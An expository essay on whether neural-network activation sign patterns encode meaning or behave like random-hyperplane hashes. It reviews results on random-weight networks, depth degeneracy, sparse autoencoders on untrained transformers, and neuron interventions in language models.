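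*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is short if a simple probe can learn the labels from few examples.

### Few bits and few examples

Defenders of the semantic reading can argue that, even if thousands of random bits let a probe recover almost anything, random features cannot explain a probe that needs only a few bits or a few examples.

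Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, and the centres of two classes lie on one axis, 3 units on either side of the origin. A neuron whose boundary is perpendicular to that axis classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly by its sign alone. Half of all random hyperplanes through the origin classify at most 58% correctly, and the best of 1,000 would typically reach about 83%. A probe would need about 50 random bits to reach 95%. A single bit with 99.9% accuracy would therefore be strong evidence that the layer is not an ordinary hash of its inputs.

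A highly accurate neuron would be weaker evidence against a hash with a learned covariance. If training stretches the important axis by a factor of 10, half of all random hyperplanes classify at least 95% of the inputs correctly. A probe then needs only a few bits to read the label, even though no individual threshold was set to match it. But such a stretch improves most of the neurons at once. If one neuron were 99.9% accurate while the rest stayed near 58%, a shared covariance could not explain the difference, and the semantic reading would be the better explanation.

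The same problem arises when the probe is trained on few examples. If training gathers each class into a narrow cone, a probe may need only one labelled example per class, whether it uses the neurons' signs or fresh random hyperplanes.

Most of the evidence on probes trained with few examples comes from continuous activations. According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that untrained networks were almost as good as trained ones for identifying parts of speech when the probe had plenty of data, but trained networks were clearly better when it had less. This is evidence that training makes information easier to extract. It counts against the strong form for that task but not against the weak form, because learned angles could produce the same advantage.

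The closest result on sign codes with few bits comes from He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, where the 40 bits from the last hidden layer did about as well as the bits from all five layers. Without a comparison with 40 random hyperplanes on the activations entering that layer, we can't tell whether the neurons' own thresholds were any better than random ones.

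## What untrained networks separate, and how depth changes it

If the strong form is right and the angles between raw inputs are enough to group the classes, an untrained network's sign codes should group them too. For the first layer, this follows from the angle law, because random neurons place random hyperplanes in the space of raw inputs. Later layers receive vectors that earlier layers have transformed, so their signs depend on how a random layer changes angles.

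### The first layer as a hash

In *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein proved the single-layer case. Their first theorem concerns a layer of m neurons with independent Gaussian weights and no biases, and a set K of inputs of length 1. With high probability, the Hamming fraction between any two members' sign codes is within δ of θ/π, where

δ ≤ C m^(−1/6) w(K)^(1/3)

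and w(K) is again the Gaussian mean width. This is Plan and Vershynin's tessellation theorem, solved for δ and applied to a layer of neurons.

We cannot simply apply the theorem layer after layer. It relates angles between real-valued vectors to distances between bit strings, but the next layer receives the real-valued activations, not the bits. That layer's signs hash the angles between those activations, so to predict the codes of a deep network, we have to track the angles from layer to layer.

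### A sign error and its correction

Giryes and colleagues also studied how a random ReLU layer changes distances, and concluded that it shrinks the distance between two inputs most when the angle between them is small. Inputs of the same class usually have smaller angles between them, so every random layer would pull each class together, and a deep stack would do so repeatedly. The paper's title asks whether such networks are "a universal classification strategy". The repeated shrinking would support the strong form, because depth alone would make the classes more distinct.

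*Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (Gulcu and Güngör, 2019) traces the conclusion to a sign error and shows that the opposite holds.

We can derive the correct formula by extending the proof of the angle law. Suppose two inputs x and y are at angle θ, and a neuron's weight vector w has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance 1/m. The neuron contributes (ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(w·y))² to the squared distance between the outputs. Expanding this square gives two squared terms and a product.

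The preactivation w·x has mean zero and variance |x|²/m, and ReLU keeps only the positive half, so the expected value of the squared term for x is |x|²/2m. For y it is |y|²/2m.

The product is nonzero only if both preactivations are positive. As before, only the part of w in the plane of x and y matters. Put x at 0°, y at θ and this part of w at φ. Both preactivations are positive when φ lies between θ − 90° and 90°, and the product is then proportional to cos φ cos(φ − θ). The squared length of the part in the plane averages 2/m. Integrating over φ gives

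E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(w·y)] = |x||y| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2πm

Adding up the contributions of all m neurons, and subtracting the product twice, gives the expected squared distance after the layer:

½|x − y|² − |x||y| ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

Giryes and colleagues wrote a plus sign in front of the second term, but it should be a minus sign. We can check this with two opposite inputs of length 1. No neuron is on for both inputs, so their outputs are at right angles, and each output has an expected squared length of ½. The expected squared distance between the outputs is therefore 1, compared with 4 between the inputs. The formula gives 1 with a minus sign and 3 with a plus sign.

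For the pairs in our running example, with all inputs of length 1, the error reverses the comparison:

| Angle | Squared distance before the layer | After, correct formula | After, with the sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°, same class | 1.00 | 0.39 (39%) | 0.61 (61%) |
| 84.3°, different classes | 1.80 | 0.63 (35%) | 1.17 (65%) |

The layer shrinks the larger distance by a larger factor, so it brings different classes together more than it tightens each class. In general, a wide random layer reduces any squared distance to between a quarter and a half of its original value. Giryes and colleagues had mistakenly given the range as between a half and all of the original value. Gulcu and Güngör list several later papers that repeated the error.

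The same calculation gives the new angle. Each output has an expected squared length of half its input's, so dividing the expected dot product by the product of the lengths gives

cos θ′ = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

The original paper gave the correct formula. Gulcu and Güngör point out that its proof uses an inequality with the correct sign, which contradicts the paper's theorem about distances.

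### From one layer to ten

Since ψ is positive for every angle above zero, a random ReLU layer reduces the angle between every pair of inputs. Differentiating the formula shows that the layer also multiplies a small difference in cosine between two pairs by 1 − θ/π. This factor is below 1, so the difference shrinks, and it is never negative, so the pairs stay in the same order by angle.

In the example, the cosines rise from 0.5 to 0.609 within a class and from 0.1 to 0.370 between classes. The corresponding angles fall from 60° to 52.5° and from 84.3° to 68.3°. The second layer's neurons hash inputs separated by these smaller angles, so their expected Hamming fractions are 0.292 within a class and 0.379 between classes. The gap is 0.088, compared with 0.135 in the first layer.

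Applying the formula repeatedly gives the angles that reach later layers:

| Random layers before the one whose signs we take | Angle, same class | Angle, different classes | Gap in Hamming fraction | Chance of the wrong order with 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0° | 84.3° | 0.135 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 52.5° | 68.3° | 0.088 | 1% |
| 2 | 46.9° | 58.3° | 0.064 | 4% |
| 5 | 35.9° | 41.7° | 0.032 | 14% |
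| 10 | 26.1° | 28.9° | 0.015 | 27% |

After ten random layers, a code would need about 6,900 bits to match the error rate that the first layer achieves with 256.

Untrained depth thus weakens the separation between classes and can't create any, because the formula depends only on the angle. With very wide layers, an input's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity are the same at every depth, so a photograph of a cat that starts closer to a photograph of a dog than to any other cat photograph stays closer to it. Nearest-neighbour classification by cosine should therefore work as well on the tenth layer's activations as on the pixels, while sign-kNN with a fixed number of bits gets worse. The effect on a linear probe is harder to predict, because each layer changes the kernel and so changes how quickly a training example's influence falls off with angle.

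When the angle θ between two inputs is small, 1/θ grows by about 1/(3π) per layer, regardless of its starting value. After 100 layers, nearly any two inputs would be a little under 5° apart.

The formula above assumes infinitely wide layers, where the angle falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth. Jakub and Nica (2023) show in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* that the angle falls faster in networks of realistic width. Each layer of n neurons also multiplies the sine of a small angle by about exp(−1/n), so the decline eventually becomes exponential.

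Layers of finite width also add randomness. For small angles, the variance of the logarithm of sin²θ grows by about 8/n per layer, where n is the number of neurons per layer. With 256 neurons per layer, an angle after 30 layers typically differs from its central value by a factor of up to 1.6 in either direction. Jakub and Nica's simulations of 5,000 networks closely matched the distribution they predicted. This variation can reverse the order of two pairs of inputs with similar angles, and a longer sign code can't correct the order because the angles themselves have changed.

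The loss of separation may also make a network harder to train. Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures for one pass through each of three image datasets. The networks with the smallest predicted angles before training tended to be less accurate afterwards.

### Order and chaos

The result is specific to ReLU and to the usual scale of the initial weights. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues derived a more general map of how the correlation ρ between two inputs' preactivations changes from layer to layer in a very wide network. Their map allows for random biases and other activation functions. The expected Hamming fraction in each layer is arccos(ρ)/π, by the Gaussian version of the angle law.

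The map's slope at ρ = 1 determines what happens to two nearly identical inputs. If the slope is below 1, they move closer together. Every pair then approaches ρ = 1, and all sign codes become the same. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase.

In the chaotic phase the slope is above 1, so nearly identical inputs move apart. Pairs approach the same correlation, which is below 1. If the weights are strong enough compared with the biases, this correlation is zero and any two codes differ in about half their bits.

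Class structure disappears in both phases because all pairs end up with the same expected Hamming fraction. In tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, correlations typically took about 20 layers to settle, while vector lengths took only about four. Differences in length, which affect the first layer's sign patterns when biases are random, therefore soon vanish as well. ReLU with the usual weights lies on the border between the phases, with a slope of 1, which is why its angles shrink so slowly.

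Chaos can make codes more useful for a few layers. Suppose two inputs of the same class are 2° apart and two of different classes are 5° apart. The first few layers of a chaotic network enlarge both angles and the gap between them without changing which pair is closer, so a short code can measure the difference more easily.

### What experiments on untrained image networks found

He et al. examined networks with a single hidden layer of 40, 50 or 60 neurons, before and during training on MNIST. Before training, almost every image already had its own code, but K-means, sign-kNN and logistic regression predicted the digits poorly from the codes.

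They attribute the poor accuracy to the meaningless outputs of an untrained network, but none of the three classifiers uses those outputs.

Code length is a more likely cause. With 40 to 60 random bits, the estimate of a 60° angle has a standard deviation of 11° to 13°. MNIST images also have a large shared component, because their pixel values are never negative and most of the ink is near the centre, so they need longer codes. Training can help a short code by shifting the boundaries and stretching the angles.

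In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) plotted activations from an untrained convolutional network with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer. They used UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat map while keeping near neighbours together as far as possible. The activations formed no clusters, but images of similar colour tended to lie near one another, and colour was related to class "to an extent".

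When they mapped raw MNIST images in the same way, the digits clustered clearly, though less well than in a trained network. They also note that a linear classifier can reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of small photographs of 15 kinds of aquatic mammals, fish and flowers reached only 37.5%. Both comparisons suggest the strong form is much closer to the truth for handwritten digits than for photographs.

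A third result comes from Ye (2025), in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, which found partial class structure before any training. Ye used MNIST and a network with three ReLU layers and no biases. The paper writes the linear formula that these layers apply to an input x as a matrix of "effective weights":

W(x) = D₃W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the layers' weight matrices. Each D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the bits of that layer's sign code, so multiplying by it sets the outputs of inactive neurons to zero.

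These matrices are a good stand-in for sign codes. With only one layer, the squared distance between two inputs' matrices would be the sum of the squared lengths of the weight vectors whose bits differ. Random weight vectors have similar lengths in high dimensions, so this sum would be almost proportional to the Hamming fraction. With three layers the relation is more complicated, but two inputs with the same code still have the same matrix.

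Ye mapped the matrices of 1,000 test images with t-SNE, another method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Before training, the zeros and sixes were already partly separate, while the fours, sevens and nines were mixed in the middle. The ones were split into several groups. After training, most digits had compact regions of their own, but the ones were still divided.

Two ways of writing a digit can have quite different pixels and therefore a large angle between them, and random layers preserve the order of angles. This can explain why an untrained network might separate ones with a bar at the foot from plain strokes, without the unintentional "style detector" that Ye suggests.

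| Source | Untrained network | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One dense layer, 40–60 neurons, MNIST | Classifiers and clustering on sign codes | Unique codes, poor class accuracy |
| Gilboa and Gur-Ari | Convolutional, 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, colour images | Map of continuous activations | No clusters, some grouping by colour |
| Ye | Three dense layers, MNIST | Map of effective weights | Some digits partly separate |

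These results are compatible. The angles between MNIST images are useful, but a code of 40 to 60 bits measures them badly. The effective weights are large matrices that combine the signs of three layers, so they may preserve more of the information in those angles. The angles between colour images are less useful.

The measurements also differ in sensitivity, because weak class structure can raise accuracy a little without forming visible clusters on a map. t-SNE and UMAP maps can also exaggerate gaps and distort distances between groups, so Ye's map is evidence of some structure but doesn't measure how much.

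### What convolution adds without training

The angle map applies to dense (fully connected) layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so each neuron receives only a patch. With random filters and no biases, the signs at one position form a random-hyperplane hash of that patch. For two images, the expected Hamming fraction over the whole layer is therefore the average angle between corresponding patches divided by π, rather than the angle between the whole images divided by π.

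The difference can be large. Suppose each of two images consists of two patches with two pixels each:

- First image: (10, 0) and (1, 0)
- Second image: (10, 0) and (0, 1)

The whole images are only 8° apart because the bright patch dominates the angle, so a dense random layer would give them different bits 4.5% of the time. The bright patches are 0° apart and the other patches are 90° apart, so a random convolutional layer, which processes each patch separately, would produce different bits 25% of the time on average.

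Even before training, convolution can make faint details count as much as bright ones. Pooling, which takes the maximum or average of values at neighbouring positions, can make the activations less sensitive to small shifts of an object. Both reflect the designers' choices about which images should count as similar. If those choices suit photographs, an untrained convolutional network could separate classes better than the angles between raw pixels do. The strong form would then be wrong that the class structure comes from the raw angles, but that structure would still not come from training.

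In convolutional networks, how indistinguishable inputs become with depth depends on the kind of input, according to a 2022 result by Nachum and colleagues that Jakub and Nica cite.

Giryes and colleagues found further evidence of this when they compared random and trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For randomly chosen pairs of images, the angle after the random network's last convolutional layer was, on average, about the same as the angle between the raw images, whereas a stack of dense random layers would have shrunk it.

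Giryes and colleagues also measured the most difficult pairs, which behaved differently. For each image, they took the distance to the nearest image of another class and to the farthest image of its own class. Gulcu and Güngör observe that in the random network the first distance tended to shrink and the second to grow, the reverse of what a classifier needs. Gulcu and Güngör take this as support for their corrected formula.

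This may only be a result of choosing the nearest and farthest images again after the last convolutional layer. If random filters change thousands of distances slightly, some up and some down, the smallest distance will usually get smaller and the largest will usually get larger.

Training changed these difficult cases much more than typical ones. For randomly chosen pairs, distances and angles in the trained CIFAR-10 network, which had an error rate of 18%, were almost the same as in the random network. But compared with the random network, it moved the nearest images of other classes farther away and brought the farthest images of the same class closer. Giryes and colleagues attribute the smaller difference on MNIST to the digits being well separated from the start. These results concern distances and angles between continuous activations, so they fit the weak form, in which training corrects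 the angles where the raw ones are misleading.

### Untrained language models that look interpretable

Tests of meaning in language models can also give similar results before and after training. Many of these tests use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, or latent, corresponds to a recognizable concept.

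Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with random weights throughout, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
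- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the matrix that turns the final activations back into tokens
- the model as it stood before its first training step
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector

Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens and had a dictionary 64 times as large as the activation vector. It used 32 latents at a time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation for each of 100 randomly chosen latents per autoencoder, based on the texts that activated the latent most. It then used the explanation to classify token highlighting in other texts as correct or incorrect. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

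In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Sixteen sample latents from the trained version scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and four from early layers of the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models.

Even a random embedding gives a token the same vector each time it appears. Random layers preserve this regularity, so the autoencoder can assign a latent to the token. In the random versions, Heap and colleagues found easily explained latents for "small", "tasks" and "papers". The control lacks this regularity because a token's vector changes between appearances.

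Class clusters in an untrained network's sign codes can arise in much the same way, because random layers preserve structure already in the input. But the autoencoders were trained and worked on real-valued activations, so the angle law does not predict their scores. The structure they had to find was also easier, because a token recurs exactly and a random network only has to preserve its identity, whereas two photographs of cats are only similar.

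The scores measured whether a latent was easy to explain, not how complex it was. To estimate complexity, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, which is higher when the activation is spread more widely. In the trained model, entropy rose with depth, from 0.01 and 0.05 for two sample latents in the first layer to 0.42 and 0.48 for two in a late layer. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. Latents in the random versions generally became harder to explain as they responded to more tokens, but the trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

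## Evidence that training gives individual signs a role

The neurons in an untrained layer are interchangeable random draws. The strongest evidence against treating sign patterns as just random hashes therefore comes from trained networks in which particular neurons, or their signs, seem to matter in ways that a new random draw would not reproduce.

### Seven usual neurons and one exception

Balogh studied the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. For each token, Balogh measured how badly a linear formula approximates what the layer does, and looked for neurons that are on at different rates for tokens with small and large errors. Seven neurons are on for 75–99% of the tokens with the smallest errors but only 16–26% of those with the largest. An eighth, number 2123, is on for 0.4% of the tokens with the smallest errors and 80.7% of those with the largest.

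The eighth neuron's state depends closely on how many of the other seven are on. The last column of the table shows how removing the whole layer affects perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Usual neurons on | Share of tokens | Exception neuron on | Average length of the layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
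|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

Balogh interprets this as a routing decision, in which the layer has little to add when the seven agree, and the exception neuron signals that the token needs the layer's full computation when they don't.

Two controls suggest that the pattern is special. The first is the set of 1,000 random groups mentioned earlier, each with seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron. The eighth neuron's firing rate varies by 94 percentage points in the real group and by at most 53.5 in the random groups. The second control is an untrained copy of the model, in which neuron 2123 was on for about 78% of tokens regardless of the other seven.

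However, Balogh selected the real group as the most extreme of 3,072 neurons and drew the comparison groups at random. The same selection can produce a similar pattern from random hyperplanes. Suppose that half the variance of the layer's inputs lies along one direction, that the rest is spread over many others, and that the tokens that depend most on the layer lie at one end of that direction. We draw 3,072 random hyperplanes through the centre of the data and pick the seven that lean most strongly one way along the direction, plus the one that leans most strongly the other way. By our calculation, this eighth hyperplane is on for about 98% of inputs when the other seven are off, and for about 2% when they are all on. Even if the direction has only a tenth of the variance, the figures are about 91% and 9%, a wider range than in any of Balogh's random groups.

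The untrained copy is a weak control for a similar reason. Neuron 2123 has no special status there, so a fair test would search the untrained layer for its own most extreme neurons. Training may well have created the dominant direction, in which case the pattern would be learned but would still fit the weak form. Balogh also reports correlations above 0.98 among the top neurons in one layer of GPT-2 Large, which a dominant direction would explain.

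The perplexity figures don't establish whether training gives individual signs a role, because the experiment removed the whole layer. Removing a layer should do the most harm where its output is largest, and any direction that predicts the size of the output would rank the tokens in much the same order. Switching off neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so its sign indicates what the layer is doing but has almost no effect of its own.

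Balogh then compared bits with real-valued activations for predicting whether a token is among the quarter with the largest errors, using eight neurons, most of them different from the eight above. The bits gave 79.2% accuracy and the real values 78.8%. Always answering "no" would give about 75%, so both improved on that by only about four points, and using bits lost no accuracy. The bits were worse at predicting the size of the layer's output, explaining 22% of the variance compared with 36% for the real values. The comparison did not include random hyperplanes, so neither result shows whether these eight thresholds are better than eight others.

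The main evidence that individual signs carry meaning is which tokens share a bit pattern. One pattern, in which a single neuron out of eight is on, was 41 times as common among mildly nonlinear tokens as among the most linear ones, and the tokens with this pattern were mostly function words such as "a", "and" and "is". However, if function words already lie close together in angle, random hyperplanes would also tend to give them similar patterns. Balogh also labelled individual neurons "general punctuation" or "subordinate clauses" after inspecting the tokens that activate them most, but did not validate these labels and warns against treating them as established.

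The pattern did not reappear in GPT-2 Medium or Large. This is weak evidence against it, because Balogh mostly tested neurons with the same indices as in the small model, and neurons that share an index in different models don't correspond to each other. Balogh also suggests that a small network may switch sharply only because it lacks the capacity for anything smoother.

### Flipping signs and replacing magnitudes

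Göring and colleagues intervened directly on the signs, damaging trained networks in two ways. They used fully connected networks trained on SVHN and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with four activation functions.

- **Sign flips.** They negated the outputs of randomly chosen neurons in every hidden layer and left the magnitudes alone. With 20% of the neurons negated, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, in all eight cases.
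- **Magnitude replacement.** They kept every sign but replaced the magnitudes with the absolute values of random draws from a standard normal distribution. With every magnitude in every layer replaced, the ResNets were still 93–95% accurate.

Flipping a sign also changes the angle of the activation vector, so we should check how much each intervention changes the vector's geometry before concluding that this result decisively favors signs.

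Suppose that a layer's activations are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. Each unflipped entry hᵢ contributes hᵢ² to the dot product of the original and damaged vectors, and each flipped entry contributes −hᵢ². Flips don't change the vector's length, so if a fraction q of the entries are flipped at random, the cosine similarity is on average

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

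For q = 0.2 this is 0.6, which is an angle of 53°.

With magnitude replacement, each entry contributes |hᵢ||ηᵢ|, where ηᵢ is the new random draw. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), and the two factors are independent, so the average product is 2/π. Both vectors have an average squared entry of 1, so the cosine similarity is also

2/π ≈ 0.64

or an angle of 50°. Replacing every magnitude in one layer therefore does almost as much damage to the angle as flipping a fifth of the signs.

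The difference is that the damaged vector passes to the next layer, where more signs are flipped. If the layers otherwise preserved angles, the cosine would be multiplied by 0.6 at each layer. After eight layers it would be 0.017, leaving the vector almost at right angles to the original. Göring and colleagues found that flipping only 10% of the signs was enough to reduce accuracy to chance. Flipping that many would leave a cosine of 0.8 after one layer but 0.17 after eight.

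When replacing magnitudes, the researchers recorded the correct signs beforehand and restored them at every layer, so the cosine is about 0.64 in both the first and eighth layers. The angle law predicts that without this correction, a vector turned by 50° would change about 28% of the next layer's signs, more than the 20% that the researchers flipped deliberately.

Göring and colleagues explain the asymmetry. They wanted to know whether a network with the right signs needs any information from magnitudes, and letting the damage spread would have corrupted the signs. The ResNets needed very little magnitude information. This does not count against the weak form, because correct signs also restore most of the angle. Under the same Gaussian assumption, a vector with the right signs and equal magnitudes has a cosine of √(2/π), or 0.80, with the original. Testing whether signs matter for any other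 reason would require matching the two interventions by angle and treating the later layers the same way in both.

The fully connected networks were less robust. Replacing all magnitudes cost about 36 percentage points of accuracy with ReLU, 34 with GELU and 32 with SiLU, but only 2 with tanh. The researchers point out that tanh treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, while the other functions have a component that is the same for z and −z and therefore invisible to the sign. The angles give a similar explanation:

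| Damage to one layer | Type of activations | Cosine with the original | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of signs flipped | Any | 0.80 | 37° |
| 20% of signs flipped | Any | 0.60 | 53° |
| All magnitudes replaced | Symmetric Gaussian | 0.64 | 50° |
| All magnitudes replaced | ReLU applied to Gaussian preactivations | 0.45 | 63° |
| All magnitudes replaced | tanh, with all outputs near 1 or −1 | 0.80 | 37° |

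The replacement affects ReLU most because half of ReLU's outputs are zero, and these become negative numbers of ordinary size. A tanh neuron with a strong input already has a magnitude close to 1, so the replacement changes its output less.

A vector 50° from the original can still give the right answer because the network's output adds up many neurons, and random errors in their magnitudes largely cancel. Göring and colleagues formalise this for the last hidden layer by replacing each magnitude with that neuron's average for its sign and keeping the trained output weights. If the neurons' signs consistently favour the right class, its score lead over the other classes grows in proportion to the number of neurons, d, while the error from ignoring individual magnitudes grows only as √d.

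In sufficiently deep and wide fully connected networks, this signs-only version disagreed with the full network on fewer than 10% of CIFAR-10 images. With a single hidden layer, even 4,096 neurons were not enough to reach that level of agreement, because the signs hardly favoured the right class. The cancellation doesn't depend on where the thresholds came from, so it would also help a layer of random hyperplanes with trained output weights if the angles entering the layer separate the classes.

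### Pushing codes of the same class apart

In another experiment, Göring and colleagues trained networks to classify SVHN images while penalizing similar codes within a class. Since a network can't learn gradually from bits that jump between 0 and 1, they used a smooth substitute. Each preactivation z became

g = 1/(1 + exp(−z/0.005))

which is almost exactly 0 or 1 unless z is very close to zero. They joined these values across all hidden layers, scaled the result to length 1, and penalized the squared dot product for every pair of images from the same class.

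A SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 neurons still reached 97% accuracy on its training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%. On average, only 34% of a training image's five nearest neighbours by sign code belonged to its class. Across networks trained with and without the penalty, a higher share of same-class neighbours was associated with higher test accuracy. The researchers conclude that similar codes within a class are necessary for generalization in these networks, though they concede that the penalty may affect correlated properties.

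Angles are one such property, and the penalty changes them almost by definition, because the squared dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their squared cosine similarity. The entries of g are never negative, so the penalty approaches zero only if two images of the same class activate almost entirely different neurons.

With ReLU, the activations themselves then become orthogonal, because only neurons that are on for both images contribute to their dot product. ReLU activations are never negative, so 90° is the largest possible angle between two activation vectors. The penalty therefore pushes images of the same class as far apart in angle as possible, while images of different classes can still share neurons. Nearest-neighbour classification by cosine similarity would fail along with sign-kNN. Both readings predict the drop in test accuracy, so the experiment does not distinguish between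 them.

The researchers also tried a more informative variant of the penalty, which penalized the similarity of codes written with 1 and −1. In these codes, a neuron that is off for both inputs counts as agreement just as much as one that is on for both. At the same strength, this variant either made training unstable or let the network keep some of its ability to generalize. They explain that two such codes can be orthogonal, with half their bits different, and still have a quarter of all neurons on for both inputs. If that is right, partial generalization survived because of shared active neurons, which contribute directly to the dot product between activations. The Hamming fraction gives these neurons no extra weight, so the result fits an explanation based on angles at least as well as one based on sign codes.

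### Neurons that separate words below zero

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence for specialized neurons in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They looked for neurons whose preactivations, collected over many tokens, have a distribution far from a bell curve. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the distance used to measure the difference. A random projection of high-dimensional data usually gives a roughly bell-shaped distribution because it adds up many small contributions, so randomly drawn weights would seldom produce such neurons unless a few unusual directions dominate the data.

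In each layer of three language models, Kong and colleagues set negative preactivations to zero for the 1% of neurons with the most unusual distributions. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would give 50.

| Model | Unmodified | Most unusual 1% of neurons | Random 1% | Many ordinary neurons |
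|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

For the last column, the researchers changed enough ordinary neurons to raise perplexity by as much as changing the unusual 1% did. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. In Llama, changing the ordinary neurons raised the error rate on eight tests of science, common sense and reading by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the unusual ones. The effect on grammar is therefore not just caused by general damage, although it is much weaker in Qwen.

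These neurons also emerge through training. In the Pythia models, they became recognizable within about the first 50 billion tokens. As their distributions grew more unusual, zeroing their negative preactivations harmed grammar more, while the control groups showed little or no such trend.

Unlike neurons in a random-hyperplane hash, the neurons in these models are not interchangeable. A random 1% of neurons made almost no difference in any of the three models. If we redrew each layer's hyperplanes from a single Gaussian, we would expect the models to lose their unusual neurons and the grammatical ability that depends on them.

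Setting a negative preactivation to zero doesn't directly change the neuron's own bit, because zero counts as "not positive". It removes the difference between slightly negative and very negative values, and this nearly destroyed performance on the grammar test in two models. The result is therefore not evidence that these neurons' signs carry the information.

Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens, such as "for" and "the", that are similar as inputs but get very different preactivations from one neuron in Pythia 1.4B. In eight of the ten most strongly separated pairs, both preactivations were negative. The neuron makes a grammatical distinction, but the useful boundary lies below zero, so the sign code does not record it.

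The researchers argue from a further test that the sign itself matters. Instead of setting the negative outputs to zero, they reversed their sign and kept their magnitude. Doing this to the most unusual 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, whereas zeroing the negative preactivations of the same share of neurons only roughly doubled it in Llama and Mistral. But reversing an output of −0.2 moves it by 0.4, twice as far as setting it to zero, and the errors can build up over dozens of layers. As with the sign flips in image classifiers, the more harmful intervention is also the larger geometric change.

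### Neurons with one main job

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called half-neurons, and estimates that about 90% of half-neurons have one main function. In many current language models, each neuron computes two preactivations from the same input. It applies SiLU to one, called the gate, and multiplies the result by the other. When the gate is clearly positive, the neuron's output has the same sign as the second preactivation. If the two signs have different functions, the hyperplane where the second preactivation is zero separates two uses of the neuron.

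In the essay's best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as proof that networks use the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

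Cammarata attributes the apparent disorder in that model's last layer to its architecture and to weak interpretability tools. Ordinary architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. The essay presents its conclusions as a working hypothesis, and some researchers remain unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

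Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme that examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron may still respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

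A neuron's output can have a clear meaning even if its threshold does not. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's running total, and training can give that vector a meaning wherever the neuron's hyperplane lies. The "John" neuron is stronger evidence of a meaningful threshold than a meaningful output alone would be, because it responds to two very different texts in which the same word is useful, and a random hyperplane would be unlikely to pick out both. But we can't estimate from one well-chosen example how many neurons have thresholds like that.

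Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a model uses for a particular task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are", not "is". They then set all but a chosen group of neurons to their average values. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference for the right verb almost perfectly.

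In a separate task, the researchers asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. By scaling the activation of a single neuron, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in most of 50 questions.

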